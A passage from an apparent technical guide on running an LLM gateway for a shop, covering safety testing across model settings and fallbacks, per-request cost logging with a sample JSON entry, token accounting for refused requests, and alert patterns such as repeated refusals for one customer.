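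Safety tests have to cover every combination of settings that a caller can reach. With 500 prompts and ten answers to each, testing the shop's two profiles takes 10,000 answers. Testing a gateway that offers three models at five effort levels takes 75,000, and each extra field multiplies the total. The tests also have to cover fallback models, even if callers can't select them, because a refusal or a rate limit can send a request to one.

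MITRE also recommends varying the settings and comparing the results, but rates this as only moderately effective because nobody can design tests for every possible outcome. This is a reason to offer fewer settings as well as to test more. The operator should repeat the tests whenever it changes a profile.

### What to record

Logs show whether the limits work in daily use. For each request, the shop could store an entry like this:

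```json
{
  "customer": "c_7f31",
  "profile": "compare_products, version 3",
  "requested_model": "large-model",
  "answering_model": "large-model",
  "output_cap": 2000,
  "output_tokens": 400,
  "stop_reason": "stop",
  "reserved_cents": 14,
  "actual_cents": 6
}
```

The version number matters because the settings behind a profile's name can change. The entry doesn't need to include the customer's text, so the shop can keep the entry for cost control without storing private conversations. For rejected requests, the shop should record the names of the unexpected fields.

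When a request falls back to a second model, one set of token counts isn't enough to track spending. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 declines a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The request counts as 535 input tokens for the first model and 412 for the second. The main `usage` field contains only the 412. The declined attempt appears in a separate list, `usage.iterations`, which includes its tokens even if Anthropic doesn't charge for them. A program that uses only the main field would miss refusals that cost money, such as those in the `bio` category, while one that adds up the whole list would also charge the budget for free refusals. The program that settles the reservation therefore needs the refusal category as well as the token counts.

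Some patterns in these logs should trigger an alert. If actual costs suddenly approach the reserved maximum, someone may have found a prompt that makes the model reason until it reaches the cap. If an actual cost exceeds the reservation, the calculated maximum is wrong, perhaps because a price has changed. Many refusals for one customer within a few minutes may mean the customer is repeating a harmful request in the hope of a different answer. Each request can pass every check on its settings, so the shop would notice the attempt only by looking at the requests together.
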